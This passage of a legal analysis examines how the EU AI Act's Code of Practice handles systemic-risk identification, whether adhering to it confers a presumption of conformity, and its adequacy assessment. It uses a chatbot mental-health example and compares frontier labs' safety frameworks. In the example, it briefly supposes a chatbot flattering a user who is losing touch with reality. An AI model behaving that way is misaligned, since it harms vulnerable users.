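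Similar rules apply to every systemic risk a signatory identifies, so signatories have an incentive to identify no more than they must. A signatory can reject a risk during identification with a few paragraphs of explanation, whereas each additional risk it identifies requires more scenarios, tests and outside evaluators. Under Measure 4.2, an identified risk could also prevent the company from releasing its model until the risk is acceptable.

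The Code doesn't prescribe particular tests for the four specified systemic risks either. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks, and that this makes their evaluations difficult to compare. Signatories therefore have a lot of freedom in how they assess any systemic risk. They can also decide that a risk needs no assessment, but only if it isn't one of the four.

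### The mental health example, step by step

The signatory in the mental health example went wrong at the first step, because nobody at the company raised public mental health, which is among the examples in Appendix 1.1. The uncertain meaning of Article 3(65) doesn't excuse the omission. A risk belongs on the list if it could be systemic, so the company departed from the Code whether or not large-scale harm to mental health turns out to meet the Act's definition.

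If the company had put the risk on its list, it could have studied it using the sources Measure 3.1 suggests. These include literature reviews, expert interviews, incident databases, and surveys and community consultations on how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. The company would also have had to consider serious incidents involving similar chatbots.

Part of the second step, analysing the nature and sources of the risk, would have been easy. With tens of millions of daily users, any effect on mental health would grow with the model's reach, and Appendix 1.3 lists both the number of users and the ability to persuade. It doesn't mention flattery, but the list isn't exhaustive, and a model that flatters a user who is losing touch with reality might count as misaligned with human values. The essential characteristics would have been harder to assess, because the company would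 have had to judge whether dependence or delusion is specific to high-impact capabilities, and the narrow and wide readings differ on that.

At the third step, the company could have rejected the risk on the narrow reading. If it did so honestly and recorded its reasons, but a court later adopted the wide reading, lawyers could disagree about whether it had broken its commitments under the Code. Measure 2.1 refers to the risks "obtained through" the process, which suggests that an honest mistake in a proper process is no breach. But in Commitment 2, signatories promise to identify the systemic risks stemming from the model, and the glossary defines "systemic risk" as the Act does. The wording of the commitment is better evidence of what signatories promised, though the company would still be in a much stronger position than one that had never considered the risk.

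If the company had accepted the risk as systemic, it would have had to write scenarios, such as one in which a lonely user talks to the model for hours a day and gradually gives up other relationships. It could then have tested the model in long simulated conversations and asked independent evaluators to do the same. It might have set its acceptance criterion as a maximum share of heavy users who show signs of dependence after three months. Measure 4.1 would allow such a criterion if capability tiers were unsuitable. The company would have needed a justified judgement, with a safety margin, that the remaining risk was acceptable, but not proof that its model was harmless.

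A company must describe in its Model Report how it looked for risks to public health. If it considered health only in connection with weapons, a truthful description would reveal that gap.

The subject could also come up again after release. In Measure 9.3, signatories commit to reporting serious harm to a person's health, "mental and/or physical", within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within ten days. They must then consider these incidents when they identify risks. A serious incident can also require the company to update its Model Report and repeat the full assessment. Even without an incident, it normally has to do this at least every six months for its most capable models. The company therefore has several chances to correct its mistake, but each depends on someone there connecting the reports to the risk.

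### What signatories have published

There is little public evidence of how signatories apply Measure 2.1, partly because the Code requires them to publish so little. Signatories give the AI Office each Framework in full and may redact a Model Report only where national security laws require it. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

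The most informative document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May 2026. It is both the public summary of OpenAI's Framework under the Code and the company's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on its own research, outside experts and governments. The categories that the document "currently addresses" are exactly the Code's four. OpenAI mentions no other risk that it considered and gives no reason for leaving any out. This doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped the open process, since the full Framework may contain more.

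OpenAI's definition of systemic risk may have contributed to this result. It covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including cases where a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage "arising from a single incident". Article 3(65) contains no such figures and doesn't require a single incident. OpenAI gives these cases as examples, so its definition can cover other severe harms, but a team looking for such disasters could easily overlook harm that builds up slowly, such as discrimination across millions of small decisions or declining mental health among heavy users.

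OpenAI also treats the four specified risks unevenly. It has tiers for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, though its weapons tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. For harmful manipulation, it has no defined tiers and calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks. OpenAI explains that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. That might justify different acceptance criteria for a systemic risk outside the four, but Measure 4.1 doesn't allow this for a specified risk. Unless the full Framework contains more, OpenAI has fallen short of the Code on harmful manipulation, which every signatory must assess.

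OpenAI's definition of manipulation is also narrower than the Code's. It concentrates on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, whereas the Code's also refers to long exchanges in which people can't reasonably detect that a model is influencing them. A company that used OpenAI's definition would be even less likely to come across harm to mental health while working on manipulation.

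OpenAI calls its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the April 2025 version explains its choice of risks better. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, all of which fall within the Code's four risks. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what earlier tools made possible, and either sudden or irreversible. These criteria give a reason for leaving out gradual harms, but it isn't good enough under the Code, because Appendix 1.2 includes speed and irreversibility only as contributing characteristics, and Article 3(65) doesn't mention them.

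For other signatories, most of the public evidence comes from general safety policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) sets several of these beside Measure 2.1, including the following three:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, of May 2025, has thresholds for weapons and for models that could automate AI research, and it keeps cyber operations under review. It makes no commitments on highly persuasive models, because Anthropic thought that the capability was not yet well enough understood.
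- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, of September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control.
- xAI's Risk Management Framework, of August 2025, divides its subject into malicious use, mainly for weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control.

The Code's four risks cover everything in these three policies. That includes automating AI research, since the Code's definition of loss of control mentions models that create or improve AI by themselves. None of the policies has a separate category for discrimination, mental health or concentration of power. Anthropic's reason for setting aside persuasion would not be acceptable under the Code, because manipulation is one of its specified systemic risks.

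These policies are weaker evidence than OpenAI's document. Companies wrote them to manage what they regard as catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's policy is older than the Code, so their EU Frameworks could look different. But in its statement on the Code, Anthropic described the new Frameworks as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy and singled out the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that starts from a policy on catastrophic risk will probably find the four specified systemic risks familiar and have to look deliberately for others.

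Reports on individual models don't fill this gap. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. The complaint was about Californian law and doesn't show what OpenAI gave the AI Office. But if the complaint is right, outsiders can't check even the assessment of a specified systemic risk, let alone a decision to reject another one.

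Signatories could publish much more without revealing anything dangerous. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how. In the template, a company always selects the four specified risks, then chooses others from a wider list by asking whether they stem from its models' advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact at scale. The August 2025 version also commits the company to describing in its model cards (public reports on individual models) which risks it considered, with "reasons for including or excluding them". Even one sentence on mental health in a model card would show that the company had considered that risk.

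A company may also study a harm without treating it as a systemic risk. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for its future models. So it was already studying the kind of harm in the mental health example when it published its framework in May 2026, but the framework doesn't mention the subject. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take relevant information about a model into account when they compile their list, and that includes the results of such tests. OpenAI may have done so and concluded that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, but it has not published that conclusion or any reasons for it.

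## Relying on the Code compared with a presumption of conformity

A provider that has assessed its model still has to convince the Commission that it did what Article 55 requires. Article 55(2) gives it three ways to do so:

- It "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance with the duties in Article 55(1), "until a harmonised standard is published".
- It can comply with a European harmonised standard, which "grants providers the presumption of conformity" to the extent that the standard covers those duties.
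- If it does neither, it "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

Only standards thus give a presumption of conformity, and codes have a different and vaguer effect. A provider that has done everything well can prove its compliance in any of these ways, so the difference matters mainly to providers that have left something out. For them, a presumption can make up for missing evidence.

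### What a presumption of conformity does

A presumption of conformity spares a provider from proving directly that it met the duty. Under Article 40(1), the presumption applies if the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, and the model conforms to the standard or to the part the provider relies on. The provider has to show that its model conforms, but not that the standard is a good way of meeting the law.

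Anyone who still disputes compliance then has to disprove it. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof onto public authorities. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), a case about public access to safety standards for toys, the Court of Justice explained that a challenger must show either that the product does not meet the standard or that the standard itself is defective. Evidence that a product caused harm would presumably not be enough unless it established one of these.

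The Court of Justice of the European Union explained why standards have this force in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a dispute between two companies over rock aggregate. Although private bodies write harmonised standards and using them is optional, the Court held that such a standard forms part of EU law because its provisions determine whether a product benefits from the presumption. It stressed that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting, and that a standard has no legal effects until the Commission publishes a reference to it. Once a product has the presumption, member states may not impose extra requirements before letting it onto their markets.

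The same judgment limits the presumption to its purpose of letting construction products circulate freely in the EU, so the presumption didn't settle whether the aggregate was good enough under the contract between the two companies. If that reasoning carries over to the AI Act, a provider could use a presumption against the Commission but not against a business customer who sued it for breach of contract.

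Under both Article 40(1) and Article 55(2), a presumption also applies only to the extent that the standard covers the duty. A standard on protecting model weights from theft would create a presumption about cybersecurity but not about risk assessment. It is harder to tell how much of Article 55(1)(b) a standard on risk assessment would cover. According to the European Commission, each standard referenced in the Official Journal will have an annex matching the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. If a standard dealt with only four risks, and its annex claimed to cover the duty only for those four, the presumption would apply only to them.

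### What a provider gains by relying on the Code

Article 55(2) includes a "presumption of conformity" in its sentence on standards but not in its sentence on codes. Courts usually assume that legislators who change their wording mean something different. Parliament and Council also extended the presumption beyond standards in Article 41, which applies it to providers that comply with "common specifications", detailed rules that the Commission may adopt when the standards bodies fail to deliver standards. The Act has no equivalent provision for codes.

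The recitals to the July 2026 amendments remove most of the remaining doubt. In them, the European Parliament and Council explain that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital can't override an article, and this one cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, where it must mean Article 55(2). But it is consistent with the wording of Article 55(2), which the same two institutions adopted. The European Commission agrees, calling the presumption "unique to harmonised standards". That wording overlooks common specifications, which also carry the presumption, but it does exclude codes.

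The Code's drafters did not claim a presumption of conformity either. In the objectives published by the European Commission, they call the Code a "guiding document" and say that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". But a presumption of conformity isn't conclusive either, since a challenger can rebut it. The statement therefore rules out treating adherence as compliance itself, but is consistent with a presumption that the Commission would have to disprove. The case against a presumption rests on the Act and its amendments.

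Relying on the Code must still have some effect, or the first sentence of Article 55(2) would be pointless. The most natural reading is that it concerns how providers demonstrate compliance. A signatory can present its Framework and Model Reports as evidence of compliance, and the Commission, which has found the Code adequate, can't easily object that the Code's procedures are unsuitable, whereas a provider that uses its own method has to defend it.

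The Commission can still ask whether a signatory did what the Code describes and whether the results show that it met Article 55. The answer depends on the evidence in each case, so relying on the Code has a weaker effect than following a standard that gives a presumption of conformity. A provider with that presumption wins if the evidence on a covered point is missing or evenly balanced. A signatory relies on the Code "to demonstrate" compliance, so it must still show that it complied, and no rule presumes compliance where its documents are incomplete.

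### The Code as a safe harbour

Some legal commentary describes the Code as a safe harbour, meaning steps that protect those who take them from liability, or says that signatories have a presumption of conformity. Other commentators are more careful. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the Code "a straightforward way to start complying" and suggests that it could become a benchmark even if some providers never sign.

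The best textual argument for a safe harbour comes from the last sentence of Article 55(2), which requires only providers that follow neither an approved code nor a standard to demonstrate alternative adequate means. A provider that does follow one seems to have nothing more to demonstrate. A practical argument is that companies that sign the Code accept outside evaluators, detailed reports and regular updates, and they might not sign if it made them no safer in law.

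The sentence doesn't fully support the textual argument. "Alternative" means alternative to a code or a standard, so a signatory doesn't have to justify a different method. That doesn't mean adherence proves everything the signatory needs to prove. If codes already had the same force as standards, the legislators would not have needed to grant standards a separate presumption of conformity.

The practical argument describes what signatories hoped for more accurately than what the law gives them. Signatories still get a method they don't have to invent or defend, and whatever the Commission has promised about enforcement. Those benefits may well make signing worthwhile without a presumption of conformity.

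A court that accepted the safe-harbour view would probably still protect only providers that adhere to the Code, which requires more than signing it. The company in the mental health example did not carry out Measure 2.1, so it would have little basis for claiming protection. The view would be more useful to a signatory that completed the whole process, considered mental health, and decided it was not a systemic risk, based on a reading of Article 3(65) that a court later found too narrow.

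### Codes of conduct in other EU laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is one of two earlier EU laws that also give codes a role. Under Article 40, industry associations can draw up codes of conduct and submit them to a data protection authority for approval. Article 24(3) allows a company to use adherence to an approved code "as an element by which to demonstrate compliance". The AI Act is more permissive, since it allows a provider to "rely on" a code and does not use the word "element". This suggests that Code documents can make up a provider's whole case for compliance. Under both the GDPR and the AI Act, though, it is up to the company to demonstrate compliance.

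The Court of Justice considered an approved GDPR code in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The public insolvency register keeps information about people's discharge from their remaining debts for six months, while the credit agencies' code of conduct provided for the agencies to keep it for three years, according to the Court's press release. The Court held that SCHUFA's legitimate interests could not justify keeping the data for longer than the public register did. According to the law firm Ashurst, SCHUFA could not base its processing on the code, even though the competent authority had approved it, because a code can't replace a missing legal basis.

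SCHUFA lost even though it had done what its code allowed, which suggests that official approval of a code doesn't protect a company against a court's reading of the law. The parallel isn't exact. The credit agencies' code permitted something that the GDPR did not, whereas the AI Code commits signatories to look for risks beyond the four, which the company in the mental health example didn't do. The GDPR's wording on codes is also weaker than the AI Act's. A court could therefore give somewhat more weight to adherence under the AI Act, but the judgment makes it unlikely that adherence would outweigh a clear breach of Article 55.

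The Digital Services Act gives codes less evidential value. Under Article 45, the Commission encourages voluntary codes of conduct and can invite very large platforms to join them when a significant systemic risk emerges. The article doesn't provide that following a code demonstrates compliance. Under Recital 104, joining and implementing a code should not in itself create a presumption of compliance, although a platform's unexplained refusal to join may count against it. The AI Act has no comparable passage about refusing to sign.

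The legislators therefore gave AI codes more weight than codes under either of these laws, but less than a standard. They knew both laws when they wrote Article 55(2), which makes it hard to believe that they created a presumption for codes without saying so.

### The missing standard for Article 55

Nobody can yet use the standards route for Article 55. Article 40(2) obliges the European Commission to request standards "without undue delay" for high-risk AI systems and, "as applicable", for general-purpose models. The Commission has made the request for high-risk systems. In May 2026, it listed ten subjects on which it had asked for standards, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and all ten concerned AI systems rather than models.

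MLex reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission was delaying the launch of standards for general-purpose models in order to test the Code first. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended Article 40(2) to add another duty to request standards, to help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product law together. The new duty covers only Chapter III of the Act, on high-risk systems. As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have requested a standard for Article 55.

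A standard would take years to arrive after a request. The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, and the work fell so far behind that the two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures in October 2025. The package included a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and it aimed to make the standards available in the last quarter of 2026. The Commission must then review each standard before publishing its reference. If a standard for Article 55 also took about three and a half years, a request in January 2027 would produce one in the middle of 2030. The work might go faster because the drafters could start from the Code.

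Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt common specifications only after it has requested a standard and the request has failed in one of several ways. Until a standard or a common specification exists, no provider can have a presumption of conformity with Article 55, even if it has signed the Code.

The delay also gives providers longer to rely on the Code, which they may do only "until a harmonised standard is published". It would make more sense for this reliance to end only for the duties that the standard covers than for all duties at once. On a literal reading, though, a first standard that covered just cybersecurity might stop providers from relying on the Code for anything, including risk assessment. "Published" should also mean published in the Official Journal, because otherwise providers could lose the right to rely on the Code before the standard had any legal effect.

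### Three providers that omit the same risk

Suppose three providers release similar chatbots and none considers large-scale harm to mental health. Provider A follows a hypothetical harmonised standard, provider B follows the Code in its work on the four specified systemic risks, and provider C uses its own method. A releases its chatbot some years after B, because the standard would end B's right to rely on the Code. In each case, the Commission wants to establish that the provider breached Article 55(1)(b).

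EU law generally requires an authority to prove the infringement it alleges. The Commission would therefore have to show, for each of the three providers, that harm to mental health was a possible systemic risk that a competent provider would have foreseen. If the risk falls outside the definition in Article 3(65), none of them has broken the law by omitting it, whatever method they used.

If the risk falls within the definition, **provider A** has to show that it conformed to the standard. Whether that helps depends on what is in the standard:

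- The standard might require an open search for risks, as Measure 2.1 does. A didn't carry out a proper search, so it did not conform and has no presumption for this part of the duty.
- The standard might deal only with the four risks and have an annex that limits its coverage to them. A then has a presumption for those risks, but must demonstrate by other means that it met the rest of the duty.
- The standard might deal only with the four risks while its annex claims to cover all of Article 55(1)(b). A then has a presumption for the whole duty, and the Commission has to prove that the standard is defective because it leaves out part of what the Act requires.

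Only the last version protects A. The Commission would have to challenge a standard it had reviewed and accepted, and A could reasonably reply that it had trusted the Commission's judgement. Even so, the standard would not have changed the duty. If the Commission proved the defect, A would lose the presumption and have to defend its omission on the facts.

**Provider B** has to show that it followed the Code and that its documents demonstrate compliance. The documents may be excellent evidence on weapons or cyber offence, but they contain nothing on mental health, and B can't cite Measure 2.1 because it skipped that part of the process. The Commission doesn't have to fault the Code or anything in B's Model Report to point out that the assessment of a foreseeable risk is missing. No court has yet decided how heavily such a gap should count against a provider, but no rule lets B use the gap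 as evidence in its favour.

If B had instead studied the risk to mental health and given reasons for rejecting it, B could rely on the Code to support its procedure and on its own analysis to support the result. The Commission would have to explain what was wrong with that analysis.

**Provider C** has to show that its own means of compliance are adequate, which includes explaining how it identifies risks and why that method is good enough. The Commission can't reject the method merely because it differs from the Code, since Article 55(2) expressly allows alternatives. In *James Elliott*, the Court of Justice of the European Union likewise accepted that companies may prove compliance without using a standard, but in *Public.Resource.Org* it observed that this can be difficult in practice because of administrative problems and extra costs. C will probably have to answer more questions than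 B about its work on the four risks.

Neither B nor C has assessed the mental health risk, and neither has a presumption of conformity, so the Commission has to prove much the same facts against both. Signing the Code makes it easier for B to defend the work it did, but gives it almost no advantage over C on this risk.

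## What the adequacy assessment and formal approval do

A provider can use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance only if the EU has accepted that code. Article 56(6) of the 2024 Act contained two procedures for this, an adequacy assessment and formal approval. The Code passed an adequacy assessment on 1 August 2025. It never received formal approval, and Parliament and Council abolished that procedure in July 2026.

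### The two procedures of 2024

The AI Office and the AI Board had to assess jointly whether a code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and then publish the result. Article 56(6) prescribed no legal form for this adequacy assessment and attached no consequence to it.

The Commission could also formally "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union", but only by adopting an implementing act under the examination procedure. In that procedure, the Commission submits a draft to a committee of member state representatives, who can block it by qualified majority.

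The Act did not define "general validity". The GDPR also uses the phrase, and allows the Commission to give an approved code of conduct general validity across the EU. Codes under the AI Act are EU-wide from the start, so it is less clear what general validity would have added. Formal approval would plausibly have confirmed in binding form that providers throughout the EU could rely on the Code. On the most far-reaching interpretation, it would also have made the Code the only way for any provider to demonstrate compliance, and Meta could no longer have used its own method. That interpretation is less plausible because Article 55(2) lets every provider use alternative adequate means, and an implementing act can't remove an option that the law itself grants.

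Even under the far-reaching interpretation, approval would not have limited the systemic risks to four, because the Commission would have approved the Code as written, including the open process in Measure 2.1.

### What changed in July 2026

The Digital Omnibus, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaces all of Article 56(6). Under the old text, the Commission and the Board assessed adequacy jointly, so a positive finding presumably needed the Board's agreement. The Commission now makes the assessment alone. It must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, but it can find a code adequate even if the Board objects.

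An amendment removed formal approval from the Act, but *Article 56* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still includes the old provision, as if the amendment had replaced only the first part of paragraph 6. The amendment's official text replaces "paragraph 6" without limiting the change to one part. Where Parliament and Council wanted to replace only part of a paragraph, as in Article 57(1), they specified which part. They also explain in recital 41 that they meant to remove the Commission's power of approval, because the Commission should adopt harmonised conditions by implementing act "only where strictly necessary".

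The Commission can still replace an inadequate code, although it has lost its power to strengthen an adequate one. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows that the amendments left Article 56(9) unchanged. Under that paragraph, the Commission may adopt "common rules" for implementing Articles 53 and 55 if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The Commission would adopt these rules through an implementing act, and they would bind every provider, including those that never signed a code.

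### What the Commission and the Board found

The Commission adopted its opinion on the Code, C(2025) 5361, the day before the Article 55 duties began to apply. It concluded that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy. The Commission reasoned that the Code has clear objectives, fits the legal framework and gives providers practical tools, including detailed appendices on types of risk and on mitigation.

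Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, reports that the Commission matched parts of the Code with particular duties in Article 55, such as reporting serious incidents under point (c) and cybersecurity under point (d). The Commission also described the appendices as guiding the identification of systemic risks.

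The appendices contain both the list of four specified systemic risks and the material for the open process, so the Commission approved the list as one part of a larger package. CADE mentions no finding that these four are the only systemic risks, and no complaint that the drafters chose too few.

The Commission had a reservation about the Code's lack of formal key performance indicators, which are measurable targets for checking whether commitments work. But it considered the reporting commitments adequate for the time being, especially those on systemic risk. This was reasonable, since Article 56(4) calls for such indicators only "as appropriate". Their absence still makes it harder to tell whether signatories carry out the open process well. One indicator could have been the number of candidate risks a signatory examined and rejected.

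The finding is also provisional. The AI Office is to monitor how signatories apply the Code and coordinate updates at least every two years, so the first update would be due by about summer 2027. New technology, emerging risks or enforcement experience could lead to earlier changes, and the Commission kept the option of reassessing the Code's adequacy. For instance, if signatories routinely skipped the search for other systemic risks, the Commission could ask for a stricter Measure 2.1.

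The AI Board made its own assessment, which the European Commission lists among the documents the Board has endorsed. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Board reached the same conclusion. Earlier, when the Board discussed the third draft of the Code, its members welcomed the recent changes, though several asked for more consultation of member states, according to minutes published by the Commission.

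### Which codes count as "approved"

Article 55(2) describes codes inconsistently. Its first sentence refers to codes "within the meaning of Article 56", but its last sentence, on alternative adequate means, refers to an "approved" code. Until July 2026, lawyers could disagree about whether the adequacy assessment was enough to make the Code "approved".

The Act's wording supported the view that only an implementing act could approve a code. Article 56 used the verb "approve" only in its provision on implementing acts, and the Act's recital on codes used it in the same way. The Commission's answers to common questions also once linked a provider's ability to demonstrate compliance to approval by implementing act. On this view, nobody had approved the Code, so its signatories would have needed alternative adequate means of compliance under the last sentence of Article 55(2), even though the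 first sentence allowed them to rely on the Code.

The main argument for the adequacy assessment was consistency with the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a code's approval requires only a decision by a data protection authority, and the Commission decides on general validity later, in a separate step. If the AI Act followed the same pattern, an adequacy assessment would be enough to let providers rely on a code, which is a modest effect, and only general validity would need an implementing act. The Commission adopted this view in its July 2025 guidelines, which accepted adherence to a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate.

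The parallel with the GDPR has a weakness, because the GDPR uses "approve" for what the data protection authority does, whereas the AI Act used it for what the Commission did by implementing act. The legislators knew the GDPR, so they may have changed the pattern on purpose. The wording alone favoured formal approval. But that reading would have left the Code without its intended role in the period before any standard existed, which is the period Parliament and Council had designed it for, and this is a good reason to doubt that they intended that reading.

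The amendments have all but settled the dispute. Article 55(2) still uses the word "approved", but the Act no longer contains a procedure for formally approving a code. If "approved" still referred to that procedure, no code could qualify, and the reference to codes in the last sentence of Article 55(2) would be pointless. In recital 41, Parliament and Council explain that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate" under Article 56(6). The Code has had such an assessment, and the new paragraph does not require the Commission to repeat it.

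The older disagreement is unlikely to matter in practice. The amendments came into force just before the Commission could enforce Article 55, so the Commission never had to decide in an enforcement case whether the Code was approved under the old text.

### Whether following an adequate code is enough

A signatory might argue that if the Code adequately covers Article 55, following the Code is enough to comply with that article. This is partly right, since the Commission can't easily object to procedures it has found adequate.

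The argument fails for a company that assesses only the four specified systemic risks, because the Code the Commission assessed also commits signatories to search for other systemic risks. The company in the mental health example can't use the opinion to excuse skipping that search. If the Code had been limited to four risks, the Commission would have had trouble explaining how the Code covered a duty that extends to every risk within Article 3(65).

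A harder case is a signatory that completes the whole process and still misses a systemic risk, perhaps because it honestly misread the definition. The exact question the Commission had to answer matters here. Under Article 56(6), it assesses whether a code covers the obligations. The amended Article 50(7), on codes for labelling AI-generated content, sets a different test: whether "adherence to those codes of practice is adequate to ensure compliance". Parliament and Council wrote both provisions in the same regulation. A code can cover a duty by dealing with all its parts without guaranteeing that everyone who follows the code will fulfil the duty.

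This contrast is not conclusive. Article 50(7) refers to the procedure in Article 56(6), which ends by requiring the Commission to publish its assessment of a code's "adequacy", so the legislators may have thought of the two tests as one. But Article 56(6) also requires the Commission to keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives. That monitoring would be less necessary if a finding of adequacy meant that adherence always led to compliance.

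The opinion's timing also limits what it can establish, because the Commission examined the text in August 2025, before any signatory had applied it to a model under the new duties. The Commission made no finding about any particular company's reading of "specific to", or about whether mental health, discrimination or anything else meets the definition of systemic risk. The AI Office had been cautious about letting the Code settle such matters. In a note in the second draft, it pointed out that Article 3(65) defines systemic risk and suggested that discussion of the definition might belong in its own guidelines.

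The opinion is not binding, so the Court of Justice could have read Article 55 as covering more than four risks even if the Commission had declared that four were enough.

### Whether the Commission could adopt a closed list

The only binding act still available for limiting the duty is an implementing act with common rules under Article 56(9). The Commission can't adopt one at present because the drafters finished the Code before the deadline and the Commission has found it adequate. The Commission would first have to reverse that finding.

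A reversal would probably be enough, but the paragraph begins with the words "If, by 2 August 2025", so a provider could argue that the date applies to both conditions and that the power has lapsed. The better reading is that the date applies only to finishing a code, because the condition about inadequacy starts with its own "if". The Commission also has a continuing duty to evaluate codes, and it would be odd if it could do nothing about one that turned out to be inadequate.

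If the Commission reversed its finding, it could include a list of systemic risks in common rules. Those rules may deal with the issues in Article 56(2), which include identifying "the type and nature of the systemic risks". The treaty rules about implementing acts determine whether that list could be closed, so that providers need not assess any other risks.

Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law that needs uniform conditions for implementation may give the Commission power to adopt implementing acts. Under Article 290, a law may authorise the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which can supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of that law. Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act but not an implementing act. If either tells the Commission that a draft implementing act exceeds its powers, the Commission must review the draft.

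The Court of Justice explained the limits of implementing acts in *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13, 2014). Parliament had challenged Commission rules for EURES, a network through which national employment services share job vacancies. The Court upheld the rules because they only added detail to the underlying law. According to the judgment, an implementing act must respect the law's essential general aims and be necessary or appropriate for implementing it. It may not amend or supplement the law, even in its non-essential elements.

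A closed list of four risks would fail this test. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess possible systemic risks, and Article 3(65) defines these by general conditions. If harm to mental health met all the conditions for a particular model, the Act would require an assessment, but the closed list would remove that requirement. The list would therefore amend the Act, even if the Commission called it a detail of implementation.

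The Commission's best defence would be that it had only applied the definition, without amending it. It might have concluded from the evidence that no risk beyond the four currently meets Article 3(65). EU courts usually give the Commission considerable latitude in complex technical assessments, so they might uphold that conclusion for the models it had studied. But providers keep releasing more capable models, and a closed list would apply to those too, whatever risks they posed. To stay within the definition, the Commission would need to let providers and the AI Office add risks as they emerged, which would mean the list was no longer closed.

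The Commission may not change a law's essential elements, even by a delegated act. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), case C-355/10, the Court annulled Council rules on the surveillance of sea borders because they involved political choices that only the legislators may make. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) quotes the Court's statement that the essential rules on a subject "must be laid down in the basic legislation and may not be delegated". Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act sent this letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, in March 2025, while the Code was still in draft. The definition of systemic risk is very probably an essential element, because it determines which dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights the most powerful AI companies must examine.

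The Digital Omnibus is further evidence that the Commission has no implied power to reduce the duty. For high-risk AI systems, Parliament and the Council expressly allowed the Commission to limit certain requirements where other EU product law gives equivalent protection. The Commission must do this through delegated acts and may not lower the level of protection, and Parliament and the Council created no such power for Article 55.

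The Commission could still do a good deal through common rules. The following table applies the same test to five possible rules.

| Possible common rule | Probably lawful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Providers must spend a minimum number of days testing each systemic risk | Yes | It adds detail on how to carry out the evaluation |
| Providers must always assess the four specified systemic risks | Yes, if each meets the definition for the model concerned | Otherwise it would add a duty that is not in Article 55 |
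| Providers may document minor systemic risks more briefly | Yes | Article 56(2)(d) calls for measures proportionate to the risks |
| Providers need not assess any risk beyond the four | No | It removes risks that the definition includes |
| Providers must assess their models' electricity use for its own sake | No | The environment is not one of the five interests in the definition |

The first three rules would give the Commission most of what it could reasonably want from a list. Providers would know where to put most of their effort, and the AI Office could compare their work more easily. Only the duty to look for other risks would remain open-ended.

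### Who could go to court

Article 263 of the Treaty allows the Court to annul acts of the EU institutions, but not "recommendations and opinions". The Court looks at what an act does as well as its title. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), it refused to hear Belgium's challenge to a Commission recommendation on online gambling because the recommendation was not meant to have binding effects.

The opinion on the Code is less straightforward than that recommendation. A positive assessment has some legal consequence, because it allows providers to rely on a code under Article 55(2), so a challenger could have argued that the Commission's finding was more than an opinion. But challengers normally have two months from publication, so the time for a direct challenge ran out in the autumn of 2025.

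The opinion on the Code could reach the Court of Justice indirectly, through national courts. If a case before a national court depends on an EU act, that court can ask the Court of Justice whether the act is valid and what it means. In *Fédération bancaire française* (2021), the Court agreed to examine the validity of guidelines from the European Banking Authority, even though banks could not have challenged them directly. A question about the opinion could arise, for instance, if a family sued a chatbot's provider over psychological harm and the provider cited its adherence to the Code. Such cases will probably be rare, because the Commission, not a national authority, supervises the models.

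An implementing act with a closed list would be much easier to challenge. Any member state, the Parliament or the Council could bring a case without showing that the act affected it. The Parliament would be the most likely challenger, as it brought both the EURES case and the sea borders case.

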